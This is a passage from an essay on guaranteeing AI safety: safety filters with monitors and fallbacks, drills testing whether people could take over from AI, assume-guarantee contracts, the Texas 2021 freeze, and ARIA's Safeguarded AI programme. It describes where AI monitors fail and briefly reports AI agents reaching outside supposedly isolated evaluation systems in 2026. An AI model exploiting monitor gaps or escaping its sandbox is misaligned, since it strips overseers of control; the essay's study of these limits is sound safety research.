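The margin is negative in a failure, so the situations where V(z) is at least 0 are those in which the AI can stay safe forever. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot tells a child to put popcorn kernels in a bowl and microwave them. Nothing is wrong when the child picks up the bowl, but if it is metal, the failure comes a few sentences later.

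An AI that followed only this policy would be safe but nearly useless. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter, which lets the AI pursue its task and overrides it only when necessary. The filter consists of a fallback policy, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still keep things safe after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail this test. They state a theorem that the filter preserves safety with any fallback, provided the monitor's predictions are correct. A poor fallback leads to more overrides and a smaller set of permitted situations.

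The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It also concedes that filters built from learned components will probably offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would still be possible.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2025) tested the idea. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, to act as both monitor and fallback for other models, using the eventual outcomes of its actions as the training signal. In the first of three simulated tasks, a language model steers a car past obstacles from a written description of the scene. In the second, it has to bring a shopping cart's total below $50 before checkout. In the third, it advises a driver played by another language model. In one version of this task, the driver listens only if the advice sounds urgent.

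| Task | Compared with | Safe outcomes without ReGuard | With ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Shopping within a budget | The same small model, untrained | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Advising an ordinary driver | Driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent advice | Driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

In the steering task, a controller with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2% of runs. ReGuard came fairly close to that but still failed in 18.8% of runs. Its monitor is a likely reason, because it caught only 56% of the actions that would leave the fallback unable to recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover, and the theorem's guarantee depends on the monitor judging that ability correctly.

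They also tried a common type of guardrail that stops the AI when it detects danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. It did not increase the number of cars that reached their goal. Adding a fallback that steered well on its own hardly helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. A review of society that looks only for imminent harm would have the same weakness.

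These worlds are tiny. The car's state is two coordinates and a heading, and it can steer left, right or straight. The shopping result comes from eight starting carts, so the improvement from 62.5% to 87.5% is a difference of two carts. An untrained GPT-4o did just as well as ReGuard. In the advice task, the researchers gave the adviser the correct steering action and tested only whether it could persuade the driver. The method also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe, which Pandya and colleagues say is still lacking in many areas where AI agents work. No such simulator exists for society, and an analyst can't make society fail thousands of times to train a monitor.

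### Measuring whether people could take over

Without a simulator, the best evidence about the fallback comes from using it. An operator can switch off the AI in one service for a set time, let people run the service, and measure how well they do, how quickly they take over, and how long they can keep it up.

Even a strong fallback is useless if it starts too late. In the unrest example, suppose that each step is a year, the officials can push by 0.2, and nobody is in control for the first k years after the AI stops. The country is recoverable only if unrest starts at or below

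2/1.1ᵏ − 1.

The limit is 1 if the officials take over at once, 0.50 after a gap of three years and 0.03 after seven. After a gap of eight years, even a country with no unrest cannot recover under the worst disturbance. When the officials' skills are declining, delay also shortens the period in which a handover is safe. If they lose 0.01 of their push each year while the AI keeps unrest within 0.1, an immediate handover remains safe for nine years, but one with a three-year gap remains safe for only five.

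Financial regulators already require limits of this kind. British banks must decide how long each important service could be down before it caused intolerable harm, and show that they can restore it within that time. An actual failure gives better evidence of recoverability than a plan does. When malware disabled the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, the company rebuilt its network in about ten days, and its chairman said staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand in the meantime. They could do this because enough of them still knew how to do the work without computers.

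Testing people without the AI can show whether such knowledge is fading. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Lost skills can also return. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s. It resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation, but the Navy still had people who could teach the subject.

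Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the complexity of legislation. These measure how much people have handed over, which is easier to track than whether they could take it back. The paper does not specify the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised". Drills could help locate them, at least for single services.

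Drills can still miss weaknesses in the fallback. Staff who know the date can prepare, so some drills should come without warning. A two-week test reveals little about how the fallback would hold up over a year without the AI, as equipment wears out and tired people leave. If one city switches off, its neighbours can send help, but they couldn't if every city switched off at once. The people in a drill may also still be using software or suppliers that depend on the AI in ways nobody has noticed. It takes 59 independent successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than 5% of the time.

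In most drills, the operator can end a failure by switching the AI back on. That may not be possible when the fallback is actually needed, so a service that fails its drill should count as having no fallback, and its certificate shouldn't be renewed on the assumption that people will cope.

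## Guaranteeing a part of the world instead of the whole

An analyst can keep the strict definition of invariance by claiming it only for a bounded system, such as a program, a DNA synthesiser or a power grid, rather than for society as a whole.

A program comes closest to the one-number system. Its state is the contents of the memory it uses, which engineers can list in full. Its rule stays the same until someone changes the code, and its inputs are strings of bits, so the set of possible disturbances is large but definite. A DNA synthesiser is harder to make guarantees about. A guarantee that it never makes a sequence on a given list concerns only the machine and its software, but guaranteeing that it never helps anyone make something harmful also involves biology and the customers. The physics of a power grid is well understood, but the grid also depends on the weather, fuel deliveries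 and what millions of people switch on.

### Guarantees that depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to handle such outside influences. Each part of a larger system gets a contract, which guarantees that the part stays in its region R as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. If x is the state of the part, y is the influence of its neighbours, and A is the set of influences that the contract assumes, the requirement is

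for every x in R and every y in A there is a u in U such that, for every w in W, f(x, y, u, w) is in R.

This is robust invariance with the neighbours as an extra disturbance that the controller can see before it acts. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) shows how such contracts can combine into an invariant region for a whole network. This requires each part's guarantee to be at least as strict as what its neighbours assume about it.

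Suppose two neighbouring countries follow the unrest rule, and a tenth of each country's unrest spills over the border:

x' = 1.1x + 0.1y + u + w, and the same for y with the roles exchanged.

If the first government assumes that |y| stays within b, the edge c of its region must satisfy

1.1c + 0.1b − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ c, which gives c ≤ 2 − b.

Each government assumes that its neighbour's unrest will stay within 0.5, and from this correctly proves that it can keep its own within 1.5. But each guarantee allows unrest of 1.5, three times the limit the neighbour assumed. If both countries start at 1.5, the worst disturbance takes them to 1.65 + 0.15 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6, even with full effort. The excess over 1 then grows by 20% per step, and both countries leave the safe set at the twelfth step.

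The contracts fit together if each country assumes 1 and guarantees 1. They also fit with any other pair of limits that adds up to 2, such as 1.5 and 0.5, provided neither is below 0.1. The governments therefore have to negotiate how to divide a shared allowance. Fixing the split in advance also rules out some safe states. For example, two countries at 1.5 and 0.4 are within the limits of 1.5 and 0.5 but violate an even split.

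More neighbours make the allowance smaller. If n countries all affect one another in this way, an equal split gives each a limit of 2/n. With twenty countries the limit is 0.1, the size of a single disturbance, and with twenty-one no safe region remains. Each of the twenty-one could still hold unrest within 2 if the others were calm.

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) automates the search for compatible contracts between the parts. Its algorithm turns each part's assumptions into extra constraints on its neighbours and repeats this until the constraints stop changing. If the algorithm stops, each part's guarantee implies its neighbours' assumptions about it.

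Even when the two countries' contracts match, the reasoning is circular, because each country's safety depends on the other's. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) notes that such circular reasoning does not by itself prove the whole safe. Arguing one time step at a time avoids the circularity. If both countries are within their limits today, each has an action that keeps it within its limit tomorrow, and the argument repeats from there. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for network systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses this induction, in which the guarantees at one step become the assumptions for the next.

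The argument can fail in continuous time, where there is no next step. Take dx/dt = √|y| and dy/dt = √|x|, with both quantities starting at zero. As long as one stays at zero, the other must too. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so both can leave zero without either leaving first. This happens because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Analysts can rule it out by assuming smoother dynamics, but they have to check that assumption too.

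If an assumption is false, every guarantee that relied on it is lost, but other guarantees may still hold. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) makes this point about a model power grid divided into three parts. An assessor can therefore list each assumption alongside whoever guarantees it. Any assumption that nobody guarantees, such as "the winter will be mild", needs its own evidence.

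### How Texas lost its gas and its electricity

When a severe freeze struck Texas in February 2021, the state's gas and electricity systems depended on each other. According to Utility Dive, gas fuels power plants, and gas producers need electricity to process and transport the gas.

Within two days, Texas's main grid lost about 34,000 of its 68,871 megawatts of available generating capacity, according to S&P Global (2021). The grid's operator ordered rolling blackouts totalling 20,000 megawatts to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days (American City & County, *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*).

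Those cuts protected the grid in the short term, but some of them also cut power to gas production sites, which reduced the fuel available to the grid's power stations. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the preliminary findings of the American energy regulator FERC, attributes the sites' power losses mainly to the deliberate cuts and to weather damage to power lines.

This loop caused only part of the disaster. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had already failed, reduced their output or been unable to start by 14 February, and the operator did not begin the power cuts until the early hours of the 15th. Wells and processing equipment had frozen first. The cold broke the assumptions of both systems at once, and their dependence on each other then made recovery harder. Nobody had written formal contracts for these systems, but a contract for a power station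 that assumed a steady gas supply, and one for a gas plant that assumed steady electricity, would both have failed that week, even if each proof had been flawless.

### What ARIA set out to build, and what it builds now

The largest effort described here to guarantee bounded systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, set out the original plan. Advanced AI would help experts build a "gatekeeper", a system that models what an AI agent would do in a particular setting and lets it operate only with a proof that the risk is acceptably low. In one sample specification, the agent must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

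The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. Dalrymple also wanted models from different domains to connect, because a lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity. Connecting them would have addressed some of the interface problems above. The larger hope was a scientific consensus strong enough to change the incentives of countries and companies. In his simplified model, countries and companies could agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards if this made the world safe within 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

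In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use these tools, and chose to broaden the mathematical toolkit instead. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to be developed without ARIA's money, and thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

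ARIA later cancelled the second phase of projects on physical systems as well. Its current *Safeguarded AI* page attributes this to the same rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not openly release dangerous dual-use AI. The first-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to completion.

Nora Ammann then took over as director, and her thesis of May 2026 replaced Dalrymple's. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had already decided to move the £18 million once meant for machine learning into the toolkit. The aim is now to make society more resilient through verified software and hardware, first in cybersecurity and then, as the tools improve, in energy, transport and medical devices.

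The programme had never promised to model society, and none of these documents attributes the change to a failure to do so. But Ammann's thesis does treat some models differently from programs, saying that in fields such as epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics, verifiers may have to check consistency rather than correctness. A model of an economy can be free of contradictions even if the economy behaves differently, so checking its consistency can't support an invariant region in the real world.

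### What a proof about software covers

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals makes a strong case for starting with software. Attackers exploit code that behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify the permitted behaviour and prove that the code keeps to it, that kind of attack is no longer possible. The main obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI may change this, because a small, trusted program can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, standard language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another.

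In the same call, ARIA acknowledges that the proof does not rule out an incomplete specification, threats missing from the list, or assumptions about the surrounding system that fail once the software is in use. It therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify for six weeks, independent attackers try to break the result for one week, and everyone reviews it in the last. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during several evaluations that developers had assumed were isolated, which shows how easily an assumption about an interface can be wrong.

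ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve deceiving people, corrupting suppliers and similar methods. If attacks on code made up 35% of the cost and verified software stopped them all, 65% would remain, or more if the defeated attackers turned to deception. The benefit would still be enormous, since ARIA puts the total cost in the trillions of pounds a year.

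### How far guarantees can reach

The dispute over guaranteed safe AI is largely about how much of the danger lies inside systems like these. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* presents five limits. Proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world, the worst AI threats are too complex to model, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. AI will not help decisively with the modelling until it is already too dangerous, and a buyer can't easily confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

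Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that flaws in the design of its software would not cause a malfunction. The verification did not cover the parachute or the transistors. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

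Dickson shows convincingly that a guarantee about a component doesn't guarantee the outcome. He is less convincing on measurement, where he assumes that a guarantee needs a precise simulation of, say, an entire human body. A sound over-approximation doesn't need such a simulation, though someone still has to find an over-approximation tight enough to be useful. A commenter also objects that Dickson attacks a broader claim than the one his opponents made. They had proposed synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving that is much easier than predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA.

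Steve Omohundro, one of those opponents, replies in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers needn't verify software in general, because they can design their own to be easy to verify. Young raises a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are computationally intractable. Omohundro's reply partly answers this too, because such results concern the hardest cases. A designer can often avoid those cases when writing a firewall, but nobody can redesign a society to make it easy to verify.

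Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of powerful AI in the open world when they argue that guarantees are important. He concedes that different advocates often make these two arguments. In his talk, he adds that building verified tools is no substitute for work on AI safety, because someone can turn a tool into an agent just by repeatedly asking it for the best action and passing the answer to a robot.

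Hatfield-Dodds's complaint shows that an argument for guarantees has to use the same domain throughout. A proof about a firewall can support a claim of protection against the attacks the firewall stops, but not a claim that an AI will be prevented from manipulating voters. The complaint doesn't show that the firewall is worthless, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal methods to be among the approaches used.

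Ammann largely accepts the narrow scope. She has never claimed that the approach would make chatbots safe or solve every AI risk. She replies that many narrow guarantees can add up to wide coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would leave a hostile person or AI with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Proofs that rivals can check without trusting each other could also help them keep agreements. She is right that partial guarantees can reduce risk, and in cybersecurity the reduction could be large. But even many partial guarantees don't guarantee the safety of the whole. The two countries each had a correct guarantee and still failed together, so covering society would also require contracts for the interfaces, including those between people.

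Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference. They suggest guarantees for some modules of an AI system, so that people have less to control. They also warn that systems that are safe alone may fail together. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those don't behave quite as people do.

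### Harms outside every contract

Even if every bounded system in a country had a correct proof and every technical assumption held, a customer could still order harmless-looking fragments of DNA from several verified synthesisers and join them at home. Depositors could empty a sound bank through software that carries out each withdrawal correctly. A government could start a war over secure communication lines. Officials could lose the ability to work without AI even though each of the systems that replaced them met its specification.

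Further contracts can close some of these gaps, for example by requiring DNA companies to compare their orders. Other gaps depend on what people believe and decide, and nobody has a contract that covers those. Anyone who presents local guarantees as a route to a safe society should therefore have to state in writing which societal harms could still occur if every local guarantee held.
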